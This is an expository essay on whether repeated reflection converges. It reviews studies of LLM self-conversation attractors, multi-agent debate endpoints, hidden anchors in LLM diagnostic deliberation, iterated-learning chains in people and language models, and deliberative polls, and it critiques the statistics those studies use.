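The best-known example is in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests. Anthropic connected two copies of the model with a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely and write in spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and some had dwindled to emoji or blank space. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it emerged without intentional training.

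Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in all but one. Use of the spiral emoji varied more, with 2,725 in one conversation and none in five out of six.

Some conversations reached the same state from starts very different from idle conversation. In automated safety tests that gave Claude a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations entered it within 50 turns. When the copies could end the conversation themselves, they did so after about seven turns, usually after expressing gratitude but before using spiritual language.

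Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, mention a possible explanation, which they credit to Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. Each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies, and the increases compound. If a tendency grew by 10% a turn, for example, it would double in about seven turns and be 17 times as strong after 30. This would fit the difference between the short conversations and the long ones, but nobody has measured such a rate. (Feedback of this kind doesn't require a partner, since a model that repeatedly paraphrases a text can also settle into a cycle.)

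Later models behave differently. For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several Claude models, using various phrasings of an instruction to act freely. The blissful ending appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1, and in none between models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Opus 4.6 ended by exchanging single emoji in 57% of conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 66%. In 55% of its conversations, Mythos Preview stayed coherent but talked repetitively about being unable to finish.

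The topics also changed between models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's or Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, and half of Claude Haiku 4.5's were about the conversation itself.

All these models received much the same invitation to talk freely, so the differences in how their conversations ended must come mainly from the models. Anthropic is unsure whether to call the patterns personalities or merely trained habits of style. Either way, the copies had no moral question to answer, so their agreement is no evidence of what moral reflection would conclude.

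### Debates on 20 topics

Ko and Geiping had their models debate 20 topics, ranging from the death penalty, animal testing and medical aid in dying to binge watching and Pokémon GO. Each debate began with the same neutral opening on its topic and ran for 20 turns. The standing instructions described one agent as intrinsically believing the case in favour and the other as intrinsically believing the case against. The two agents were copies of one model in some debates and different models in others.

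To compare debates, Ko and Geiping turned each response into an embedding of 384 numbers. They then subtracted the average embedding for the topic, so that a debate about zoos wouldn't look distinctive just because it mentioned animals. When copies of one model debated each other, the responses began close to those of other models and moved towards a region typical of that model. This also happened when the agents had neutral roles instead of opposing ones.

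The subtraction also removes any conclusion that all the models share. If every model ended up opposing the death penalty for the same reasons, most of that agreement would disappear from the data. Ko and Geiping report that the endpoints group by model and not by topic, but the subtraction already made this result likely. Even so, the grouping by model was weak, with a silhouette score of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1.

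Ko and Geiping also repeated some of the same-model debates with three random seeds, and the runs returned to similar regions. This is the closest the study comes to exact reruns. But they show the result only as paths on a two-dimensional plot and don't report how far apart the repeated endpoints were. The spread within each model's region comes mainly from differences between topics, so it isn't a noise floor.

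### Checking the separation score

Ko and Geiping's main evidence for separate regions is a score comparing each model's endpoints with those of its nearest rival. The score is the average squared distance between an endpoint of the model and an endpoint of the rival, divided by the average squared distance of the model's endpoints from their own centre. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 as a sign that the rival lies further away than the model's own spread, and every model scores above 1.

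However, the average squared distance between two sets always equals g² + W_A + W_B, so

score = 1 + (g² + W_B)/W_A.

The score therefore exceeds 1 even when the centres coincide, and equals 2 when the two sets are identical. An alternative in the appendix measures distances from A's centre and is always exactly 1 lower. It still includes the other set's spread, so identical sets score 1.

The last column below gives g², calculated from the published figures by removing W_B as well. Each model's F-ratio, also from the appendix, is the variance between the centres of all eight models divided by that model's own spread.

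| Model | Published score | F-ratio | g²/W_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 4.10 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 0.98 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 2.14 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 0.51 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 2.06 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.94 | 0.3 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.79 | 0.3 |

Gemini Flash's high score comes mostly from its own small spread. It would have scored 3.0 even if it had the same centre as its rival. For Grok and Nemotron, the squared gap is only about a third of the model's own spread. Gemini is also listed as the nearest rival of every other model, partly because the score is biased toward rivals with a small spread. Some models may therefore have a closer neighbour than the one listed in the table.

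Some separation does remain. The squared distances between the centres of two models' sets of 20 endpoints are roughly five or more times what chance would produce if both sets came from the same source. Across all eight models, differences between centres account for about half of the variance among endpoints after topic averages are removed. Ko and Geiping are therefore right that the models have recognisably different endpoints, even though their score can't show it. The other half lies within models, so each model's endpoints cover a broad region.

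It is less clear whether these regions are attractors, which would draw in runs from different starts. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics shrank by 13–40% for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen. It grew for the other five models, reaching 2.6 times its initial size for Claude Opus, which debated for only ten turns. Six of the eight models have exactly the same spread at the first turn, presumably because that turn was the shared opening, so these figures may partly reflect the difference between a short opening statement and a full response. They still give little evidence that most models' debates on different topics were converging.

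### Pairs of different models

Ko and Geiping paired different models in 17 combinations. On average, the distance between the two models' final responses was 24% smaller than when each model had debated a copy of itself. It was 68% smaller for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, but no smaller for Grok with Gemini Flash.

They also estimated which model in each pair had moved more. They started from the endpoint a model reaches when talking to a copy of itself, and measured how far it moved from there towards the endpoint its partner reaches with its own copy. A score of 0 means no movement and 1 means it moved all the way. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67, so they conclude that Haiku resists influence and nano is easily influenced.

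This measure is positive on average even if partners have no influence. Each model's starting reference is a noisy endpoint. When that endpoint is unusually far from the partner's, a fresh debate will probably end closer by chance, and the difference is counted as movement. If each model's variance between reruns equaled the squared gap between the two models, the expected value without any influence would be about one third. Haiku could therefore have scored 0.27 without being influenced, and a model whose debates vary more between reruns will look more easily influenced. Repeating every debate several times and averaging the endpoints would reduce the problem.

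There is better evidence that habits of style pass between models. Another language model rated each turn for traits such as flattery, agreement and comments on the conversation itself. Haiku commented on the conversation far more than any other model, and its partners did so more with Haiku than with copies of themselves. Anthropic found the same habit in Haiku 4.5 when its copies talked freely. Two research groups found this habit in quite different settings, which is a good reason to think it belongs to the model.

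### Similar style, different stance

After every turn, each agent also rated six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), such as "I support tuition-free public college." When copies of one model talked without assigned sides, their average position levelled off at a different value for each model. Grok leaned towards support, and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint.

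When models were assigned sides and given different partners, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften towards neutrality whichever side they had. They did so even though the instruction to believe that side stayed in place for the whole debate. GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok kept an extreme position throughout.

Grok's conversations also show why a researcher can't infer stance from style. The supporters and opponents in them came to write responses with similar embeddings, but their stated positions remained far apart.

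Even a steady average stance isn't necessarily a moral view. The averages combine stances on the death penalty, school uniforms and New Year's resolutions, and a model could reach 3.5 by mildly supporting everything or by strongly supporting some proposals and rejecting others. Ko and Geiping also don't report whether repeated debates on one topic ended with the same stance.

The ratings of each turn give a further reason to doubt that longer conversation amounts to deeper reflection. From the opening turns to the last three, the average score for agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score for arguing from logic and evidence rather than feeling fell from 0.41 to −0.19, and hedging fell too. These ratings are another model's judgements, and there may be less left to argue about in late turns. But if the ratings are roughly right, the agents were agreeing more while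 giving fewer reasons.

### A hidden anchor

Embeddings and average stances don't show what pulls a conversation towards its endpoint. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tried to infer the pull from how agents' opinions changed. Their task was medical diagnosis, which has a correct answer. Three copies of a model received a list of symptoms, and each gave probabilities for its top five diseases out of 42. In each of five further rounds, every copy saw its own last answer and one neighbour's, then answered again. There were 90 runs, covering three models, ten cases and three random seeds.

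In simple theories of group opinion, each agent moves part of the way towards its neighbours, and perhaps back towards its own first opinion. No probability can then leave the range where the group started. Yet in one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's first answer. To allow for this, Pokharel and Dantu gave each agent a hidden anchor, a fixed opinion that keeps pulling it whatever its neighbour thinks:

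x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + α[x_j(k) − x_i(k)] + β_i[b_i − x_i(k)].

Here x_i(k) is agent i's opinion in round k, x_j(k) is its neighbour's, and b_i is the anchor. α is the strength of the neighbour's pull, and β_i is the strength of the anchor's. Suppose an agent gives COVID 60%, its neighbour gives it 70%, the anchor is at 95%, α is 0.3 and β_i is 0.34. The neighbour's pull adds 3 points and the anchor's adds 11.9, so the agent's next answer is 74.9%, which is higher than either agent's previous opinion.

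In a perturbation experiment, if all the agents have the same β and their anchors stay fixed, each round multiplies the difference between two groups' average opinions by 1 − β. This is the earlier one-number rule with *a* = 1 − β. With β at 0.34, about the average that Pokharel and Dantu estimated, *a* is 0.66 and an eighth of the original difference would remain after five rounds. Without anchors, each group's average opinion would never change, so any initial difference between groups would last.

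The anchor model fitted the observed changes much better than the simple theories did, but it was bound to because it has many more adjustable numbers. Pokharel and Dantu therefore fitted it to two of the three runs of each case and used it to predict the changes in the third. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average change.

| Model | Neighbours only | Neighbours and first opinion | Hidden anchor | Cases where the anchor model was best |
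|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 2 of 10 |

For Llama, an anchor estimated from two runs helped to predict a third, which would be unlikely if the estimate had only captured accidents of the first two. For gpt-oss, the anchor made predictions worse. One COVID case, which scored −9.43, accounts for nearly all of the anchor model's average of −0.94, but the model still does worse without it, averaging about 0 over the other nine cases compared with 0.14 for the neighbours-only model. Neither model describes gpt-oss well, so Pokharel and Dantu's claim that its deliberation is essentially linear consensus is too strong.

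The result for Llama is also less firm than it looks. It rests on ten cases, with only five changes of opinion per agent in each run. Llama scores 0.81 on the COVID case in the main analysis, but −0.12 in a separate test of the same case in the appendix. Pokharel and Dantu attribute this to the small number of rounds. They also caution that they inferred the anchor from the answers rather than finding it inside the model.

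An ordinary rise in confidence might produce the same pattern. Suppose Llama becomes surer of whichever diagnosis is ahead each time it sees another copy agree. Its reruns would usually start with the same favourite and become nearly certain of it, so a fitted anchor would end up near 100% for that disease. A researcher could test the two explanations by giving the agents first answers that favoured the common cold. The agents would return to COVID if they had a fixed anchor, but would settle on a cold if agreement were raising their confidence, which would mean there were two attractors instead of one. Pokharel and Dantu varied only the random seed, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

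The anchor also didn't reliably lead groups to the correct disease. Llama's groups ended with it in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models. With 30 runs per model, that difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to treat a strong pull toward an answer as a sign that the answer is correct.

### Whether the attractor belongs to the model or the question

Suppose copies of one model always conclude that the woman should give away 10% of her income, and copies of another always conclude 30%. The endpoint then depends on which model is reflecting, much as long conversations between Anthropic's models ended differently once newer models stopped drifting into expressions of bliss.

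A researcher could find out which kind of attractor she has by running five models on 20 moral questions, with two starts per question and ten runs per start, for a total of 2,000 conversations. If a model ends the same way whatever the question, for example by calling for balance, the attractor is a habit of that model. If its endpoints differ between questions but stay the same across starts, it may have a settled view on each question. If different models also reach the same view on a question, the agreement has a cause outside any one model. That cause could be the strength of the arguments, but the models could also share a mistake, because they learn from much of the same text and go through similar training.

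She should keep style out of the comparison, for example by giving each final transcript to a fresh copy of a single model and asking it for the recommendation and its reasons in two plain sentences, with no names or pleasantries. She could then compare those summaries, along with the verdicts that the original agents give on new cases. She should not subtract the average for each question first, because that would remove the agreement between models, which is one of the things she is looking for.

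## Transmission chains and convergence to prior beliefs

In the previous section's conversations, each model could reread what the other had written. In a transmission chain, each person or model receives only what the one before it produced, as in the game of telephone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning* traces modern experiments of this kind to Frederic Bartlett's work on memory. In 1932 he described having people reproduce a picture or story from memory, then giving each reproduction to the next person to remember.

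In iterated learning, each learner infers a rule from the previous learner's behaviour and acts on it, producing the behaviour the next learner learns from. The starting point of such a chain can stop affecting its conclusion, for a reason unrelated to whether that conclusion is a good one.

### Ten decisions per generation

Suppose a mother believes that people ought to accept 90% of the appeals for help they receive. Her daughter watches her respond to ten appeals, infers the share θ that people ought to accept, and later responds to ten appeals herself, accepting each with probability θ. The granddaughter learns in the same way from only those ten responses, and so on down the family.

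Before she has seen any decisions, each learner suspects that θ is somewhere near a half. Her prior, meaning the probabilities she assigns before seeing the evidence, is the distribution Beta(5,5). This is a bell-shaped curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and it carries as much weight as ten earlier decisions, five of them yes and five no. If she then sees k acceptances out of ten, her updated probabilities, or posterior, are Beta(5 + k, 15 − k), with a mean of (5 + k)/20. She draws her own θ at random from the posterior, so the more probable values come up more often. Since k averages 10θ,

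expected next θ = (5 + 10θ)/20 = 0.25 + 0.5θ.

The table follows this family and another in which the first member believed in accepting only 20% of appeals.

| Generation | Average θ, started at 0.9 | Average θ, started at 0.2 | Gap | Standard deviation among chains from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.425 | 0.175 | 0.14 |
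| 3 | 0.550 | 0.463 | 0.088 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.481 | 0.044 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.513 | 0.491 | 0.022 | 0.15 |

The gap halves each time, as in the earlier one-number rule with *a* = 0.5. After five generations, you could hardly tell from a descendant's views which family she came from.

After five generations, though, two chains still differ by about 0.17 on average, whether they started at the same value or at 0.9 and 0.2. One chain's final descendant might accept 35% of appeals and another's 65%. The starting point no longer has an effect distinguishable from the noise between chains, but that noise is large.

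### Why the prior returns

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that this happens in general. They were interested in languages, where the "hypothesis" is a grammar and the "data" are the sentences a child hears, but the proof applies to any rule and any evidence. Write h for a hypothesis and d for the data a learner sees. By Bayes' rule, her posterior is

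P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h)/P(d),

where P(h) is her prior, P(d|h) is the probability that someone who holds h produces d, and P(d) is the average of P(d|h) over the prior.

Imagine a great many chains, and suppose that in some generation the share of learners who hold each hypothesis happens to match the prior. They will then produce each set of data d with frequency P(d). The next learners draw from their posteriors, so the share who end up with hypothesis h is

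Σ P(h|d)P(d) = Σ P(d|h)P(h) = P(h),

where the sums cover all possible data. The last step follows because the probabilities of all the data that h could produce add up to 1. A population that matches the prior will therefore go on matching it. Standard results about memoryless random processes then show that chains approach this distribution from any start.

Intuitively, the first learner's evidence enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every generation. Better evidence only slows the process. If each woman saw 100 decisions instead of ten, the gap would shrink by only 9% per generation and take about 36 generations to fall to 0.022, but the long-run distribution would still be Beta(5,5).

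The proof needs several conditions:

- All the learners have the same prior.
- They know how their predecessors' rules lead to behaviour.
- They draw from the posterior.
- They see nothing except the previous learner's output.
- The chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, and doesn't alternate between them in a fixed rhythm.

The last condition fails if the chain can reach a rule it can never leave. This would happen, for example, if anyone who saw ten refusals became certain that one should never help, and everyone after her copied her perfectly. If there were two such rules, the starting point would affect which one the chain ended up with.

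Griffiths and Kalish also use "prior" broadly, to mean anything that makes one hypothesis easier to adopt than another, including limited memory and experience in other areas of life. A family might drift towards accepting half of all appeals because that rule is easy to remember, even if nobody in it had any moral conviction about the matter.

### Learners who choose the most probable rule

Griffiths and Kalish also studied learners who always adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. With these learners, the chain no longer reproduces the prior.

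They illustrate this with two languages, and two moral rules work the same way. Suppose one rule is to help anyone in serious need, the other is to help only people you have a relationship with, and the two agree on half of all cases. Each learner sees one case and her predecessor's verdict on it. In 5% of cases, the predecessor mistakenly gives the verdict her rule forbids. Every learner initially gives the first rule a 0.6 probability of being right.

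If learners draw from the posterior, 60% of chains follow the first rule in the long run. If they choose the most probable rule, about 95% do. A learner who sees a case on which the rules agree can't tell from the verdict which rule the previous person followed, so she always chooses the first rule, which she already favoured. The successor to a follower of the second rule therefore switches with probability 0.525 (0.5 from cases on which the rules agree, plus 0.025 from slips on the other cases). The successor to a follower of the first rule switches with probability 0.025. The long-run share of the first rule is 0.525/(0.525 + 0.025).

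An initial preference of 0.9 gives the same 95%, because it leads to the same choice in every case. So near-unanimity at the end of a chain can come from a weak preference or a strong one. The percentage depends on how often the rules agree and how often people make mistakes, and neither is a reason to prefer a rule.

In the family example, choosing the most probable θ each time would still pull the average to 0.5, but the standard deviation across chains would be about 0.10 instead of 0.15. A researcher who assumed the endpoints directly reflected the prior would overestimate how firm people's initial opinions were.

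### People who learned from earlier participants

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) tested the prediction on 288 psychology students, using a task where earlier experiments had shown what people tend to expect. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and had to set a vertical bar to the height that went with it under an unknown rule. After each of 50 training trials, the computer showed the correct height. The student then gave 50 answers without feedback, and those answers became the "correct" heights for the next student. The students didn't know that their answers would be used to train someone else.

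There were 32 chains of nine students, eight chains for each of four starting rules. The vertical bar grew with the horizontal one under the first rule, shrank under the second, and followed a U-shaped relation under the third, while the fourth paired the bars at random. People expect the first kind of rule, and 28 of the 32 chains ended with it. Eight of those had started with it, so the more informative figure is 20 of the 24 chains that started with a different rule. Three chains ended with the second rule, and one never settled.

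*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) summarises the result as convergence within one to four generations whatever the starting rule, which slightly oversimplifies it. All eight chains that began with the opposite rule passed it on for at least one generation. The three that ended with it may have needed more time to converge, or people may also expect that rule, though less often. Kalish and colleagues favour the second explanation, but say they would need much more data to map the whole distribution of expectations.

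This is good evidence that the starting point of a chain of real people can lose its influence on later answers. The match with theory is looser than it might seem, since learners who chose the most probable rule would also end up mostly with the expected one. The task was also very different from forming moral views. The students were learning a rule about bars on a screen, and they had no stake in it, no arguments for it, and no chance to ask their predecessors why they had answered as they did.

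### Coin flips and false priors

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, ran chains of language models that closely resemble the family example. They told a model how many of ten coin flips had landed heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 flips. They then simulated ten flips of a coin whose chance of heads matched the prediction, gave the result to the model in a new conversation, and repeated the process. They tried different starting numbers with six models from 2024.

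For Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B, each model's chains ended with the same distribution wherever they began. The distribution was bell-shaped and centred on 0.5 for the two Claude models, while Llama's predictions leaned towards tails. GPT-4o-mini's endpoints depended on where the chain began.

Cui and Yu explain the difference with a simple calculation. Suppose a model has no prior and repeats the share of heads it last saw, so that seven heads out of ten becomes a prediction of 70%. Eventually a set of ten flips will come up all heads or all tails by chance, and the model will then make the same prediction forever. The share stays the same on average, so a chain that starts from nine heads out of ten has a 90% chance of ending at all heads and a 10% chance of ending at all tails. If the starts are balanced, half the chains end at each extreme, and a researcher could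 wrongly conclude that the model has a prior that every coin is completely biased. Cui and Yu call this a false prior. A moral chain could produce one too, with half the runs ending at "always help" and half at "never help" although the model favoured neither.

Cui and Yu recommend varying the start to find out whether a model is sampling from a posterior. The test is useful, but it detects a pull towards some expectation rather than random choice. A learner in the family example who always adopted the posterior mean, (5 + k)/20, would make no random choices, yet her chains would still end up independent of their starts. Their endpoints would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, well below the prior's 0.15. Cui and Yu acknowledge that a deterministic learner might pass, and say that passing usually indicates a prior of some kind. That is reasonable, but the distribution of endpoints may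 still differ in shape from the prior.

### The telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed whole texts along chains of 50 steps. They used 20 starting texts written by people, six models, and three instructions, which were to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They ran five chains for each combination, or 1,800 in total. At every step, software scored the text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

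They then fitted a straight line that predicted a text's final score from its initial one:

final score = I + s × initial score.

If *s* is 0, the start makes no difference on average, and if it is 1, differences between starts persist in full. They define the strength of an attractor as 1 − s and its position as I/(1 − s), the score that would stay unchanged. In the family example after five generations, *s* is 0.03, so the strength is 0.97 and the position is 0.5.

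Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. Attraction was stronger with open-ended instructions than with rephrasing, which largely preserved a text's positivity. A model's first output could be a poor guide to later ones in the chain. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

The straight line can be misleading when there is more than one attractor. For both Llama 3 models, final positivity fell into two clusters. If every start led to a cheerful text half the time and a gloomy one the other half, the line would be flat, and the formula would give a strong attractor midway between the clusters, where hardly any texts ended.

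Moral and social content has had less attention. Perez and colleagues cite an earlier study by Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in which chains of language models showed several biases that people also have. They tended to preserve negative information over positive, and favoured gender stereotypes and information about social matters and threats. If a model retold the woman's reasons for giving to charity, the shocking details of a famine might therefore survive while her doubts about the charity disappeared. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes chains that end with human readers, to measure how the retelling changes people's perception, trust and judgement. It would be sensible to add human readers to a moral chain too.

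None of these studies asked the last model in the chain for a moral verdict, so they show at most a shared style and can't establish a shared moral position.

### Paraphrases that alternate

Repeated paraphrasing allows much less freedom. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase each result in turn, for 15 rounds. The wording usually settled into a two-step cycle. In one example, a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate alternated between describing a "safeguard" that prevents a majority from "dominating" the minority and a "protection" that stops the majority from "overpowering" the minority.

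The researchers measured this two-round cycle by comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier. A score of 1 means the two are identical. The eight models they tested in English included Llama3-70B, which scored 0.60, and Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 0.86. Switching between four models, or between four differently worded instructions, didn't break the cycle. In a separate test on paragraphs, the researchers altered 5% of the text after every round. The score was 0.77 without alterations, 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, 0.66 when they inserted or deleted words, and 0.62 when they swapped words.

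These edits resemble the small perturbations in an experiment on reflection, but the score compares each chain only with its own recent past, so it can't show whether a perturbed chain has settled into a different stable cycle from the one it would otherwise have reached.

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) ran longer chains of 50 rephrasings and looked for exact repetition. When the model always chose the most probable next word, most chains soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", a Qwen model alternated between a version with "begin" and one with "start", while a Llama model alternated between a sentence in which a story "commences" and one in which a narrative "begins". When the models chose words partly at random, they kept producing new sentences for much longer. This is compatible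 with the cycles that Wang and colleagues found, because Wang's team counted near-repetition and kept the most probable of ten paraphrases at each step, which removes much of the randomness.

A perfect two-step cycle violates one of the conditions of the convergence theorem. After 50 steps, whether the Qwen model writes "begin" or "start" still depends on the chain's starting point. More importantly, a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so Singer's argument and the argument from relationships should each lead to a different cycle, which preserves the original opinion even though the original wording is lost.

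Geng and colleagues also note a limit on chains in which every step follows the same procedure and depends only on the previous text. Two sets of runs from different starts can never become statistically easier to tell apart than they were at the beginning, because any information the last text contains about the start must have passed through every text in between. Two particular texts can still drift further apart in wording or meaning.

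### One person rereading her own conclusions

A person's reflection could form a chain if her answers in one round became her starting point for the next. In *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish ran category-learning experiments that generated a participant's next problem from either the participant's own previous response or someone else's. A diary can create a similar chain for moral views. Suppose the woman writes down each January what she decided about ten appeals and forgets everything else. The following year she reads only that page, works out what she must have believed, and decides about ten more. A language model does something similar if it summarizes its reasoning briefly, clears the rest from its memory and starts again from the summary.

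This is flawed as reflection because it counts the prior twice. Suppose she first sees someone accept nine of ten appeals. Combined with her prior, this gives an estimate of 0.7, so she accepts about seven of the next ten. A year later she treats those seven acceptances as fresh evidence and arrives at 0.6, although her decisions already reflected her prior and nothing has happened since to justify the change. A daughter makes the same mistake if she takes her mother's decisions as new evidence about what is right, even though they are different people.

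Memory corrects this. If the woman remembers the nine acceptances and knows that her own decisions add no information, she stays at 0.7. Even an imperfect correction makes a large difference. Suppose each generation of the family rereads the original ten decisions as well as the previous learner's. The average then settles where

θ = (5 + 9 + 10θ)/30,

which is 0.7. In the family whose original record contains only two acceptances, it settles at 0.35. Half of the initial gap of 0.7 now lasts forever, although the learners and their prior are the same as before.

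However, memory doesn't always restore the start. When Wang and colleagues showed the model its previous paraphrase alongside the current one, the texts settled into a three-step cycle instead of a two-step one. The model avoided both recent versions and returned to the one before them. A person reflecting who remembers her last two positions and feels that she ought to say something new might also repeat a longer cycle without making more progress.

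New arguments also change where a chain settles. Suppose each learner also sees ten new decisions from an independent source that accepts 80% of appeals. The average then settles at 0.65, between the prior's 0.5 and the source's 0.8, wherever the chain began. This convergence is partly a response to evidence. But if one family keeps seeing decisions from that source and another from a source that accepts 20%, their averages will settle at 0.65 and 0.35 instead of converging.

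So a long reflection most resembles a transmission chain when the reflector carries over only her latest conclusion and hears nothing new. The committees and debates described earlier usually keep more of their history, although a system that drops old text becomes more like a pure chain as it runs. A chain can also lose information because each message is too short to hold it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), which studies how models pass on knowledge about a task, separates this loss from the loss caused by the chain itself. Without that distinction, a poor summary of an argument in a moral chain could look like a considered rejection of it.

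### Agreement without merit

In a pure chain that meets the theorem's conditions, the quality of the first argument can't affect the long-run distribution of views. It will be the same whether a family of runs begins with a sound case for generosity or a fallacious one. If the distribution is narrow, that is because the prior is narrow, even though the agreement between runs will look like a discovery. The hidden anchor inferred for Llama in the previous section could be a pull toward the prior.

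The endpoint may still be right. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) describes chains of simulated learners who estimate the probabilities of three outcomes. Each learner gets some fresh evidence, but the messages between generations are very limited, which pushed the learners' beliefs towards treating the outcomes as equally likely. When the true probabilities were 50%, 25% and 25%, which is fairly close to equal, chains did better than learners on their own even when the messages carried very little information. In this case the distortion happened to push beliefs towards the truth, which nobody could have learned from the chains' agreement alone.

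To find out how much of an agreement comes from the learners, a researcher could run chains on the charity question with several models. Some chains would get a strong argument at the first step only, some would get it at every step, and some would get an obviously flawed version at every step. If each model returns to its own figure in all three conditions, the endpoint reflects the model's biases. If the strong argument moves the endpoints and the flawed one doesn't, the models are responding to something in the argument itself.

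## Groups of people deliberating in parallel

Members of a jury or a citizens' assembly can ask each other for reasons, unlike learners in a transmission chain, who never meet. Organisers sometimes have dozens of these groups discuss the same question at once. A group can discuss a question for the first time only once, but if organisers assign people to groups at random, the groups start from roughly similar positions and a researcher can compare where they end.

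### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly.

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the population and survey its members' opinions.
2. Everyone receives the same balanced briefing.
3. The organisers randomly assign the participants to groups of about 15, each with a moderator who intervenes lightly.
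4. Group discussions alternate with plenary sessions, where a panel of experts answers the groups' questions.
5. Everyone fills in an anonymous questionnaire again.

Participants don't have to reach a decision or agree with each other, and the organisers discourage votes and shows of hands along the way.

Each small group is close to a reflection run. All the groups have the same question, briefing, experts and timetable, and the mix of people differs only by chance. The groups aren't exact reruns, since they contain different people. They also aren't fully independent, because everyone attends the same plenary sessions and may talk to members of other groups over lunch, which would tend to hide any divergence.

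Some of the questions are plainly moral. Participants in one British poll were asked whether the National Health Service should cut down on intensive care for very premature babies who might not survive. Those in another were asked whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to let a guilty one go free. Many other questions, such as how a region should meet its future electricity needs, depend at least as much on facts as on values.

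### Differences before anyone speaks

Suppose 300 people, in 20 groups of 15, discuss how much the woman should give to charity. Before the discussion, their individual answers have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The groups' average answers will already have a standard deviation of about 12/√15, or 3.1 points, so the averages of two groups will typically differ by 3.5 points.

After the discussion, the researcher needs to know how far apart the groups would have been if talking had not affected which answers ended up in which group. She can find out by random regrouping, the permutation test described earlier with people in place of runs. She randomly sorts everyone's final answers into 20 new groups of 15, repeats this a thousand times, and compares the spread of the new groups' averages with the spread of the real groups' averages.

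If the individual answers still have a standard deviation of 12 points, the regrouped averages will have a standard deviation of about 3.1. Suppose the real groups' averages have a standard deviation of 5. The excess, √(5² − 3.1²), is about 3.9 points, and it must come from something that members of a group shared. The real groups' standard deviation could also fall below 3.1, if groups that happened to start with generous members moved further down than the others.

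Random regrouping shows that the discussion mattered but not how. A group might have magnified a chance majority among its members, or someone might have told a moving story in one room and not in another. To separate these, suppose each person's final answer depends on her own first answer and on her group's average first answer:

final answer = c + b × own first answer + g × group's average first answer + accidents.

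Averaging over a group gives

group's final average = c + (b + g) × group's first average + accidents.

Discussion therefore multiplies the initial gap between two groups by b + g, which takes the place of *a* in the earlier one-number rule. If b is 0.7 and g is 0, the gap shrinks by 30%. If b stays at 0.7 but g is 0.5, the gap grows by 20%, even though two members of the same group still move closer together.

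### Twenty-one polls

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) pooled 21 deliberative polls from Britain, the United States, Australia, Bulgaria, China and the European Union. They report 372 small groups, although their list of polls adds up to 397. They counted each group once for every issue it discussed, which gave them 2,601 cases.

They put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for three effects that critics of group discussion often predict. Homogenisation means that the standard deviation of opinions within a group falls. Polarisation means that the group's average moves towards whichever end of the scale was nearer at the start. Domination means that the average moves towards the initial views of the group's more advantaged members.

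| Effect | Average size | Standard error | Share of cases showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 0.013 | 0.003 | 59.5% |
| Polarisation | −0.022 | 0.010 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 0.004 | 46.4% |
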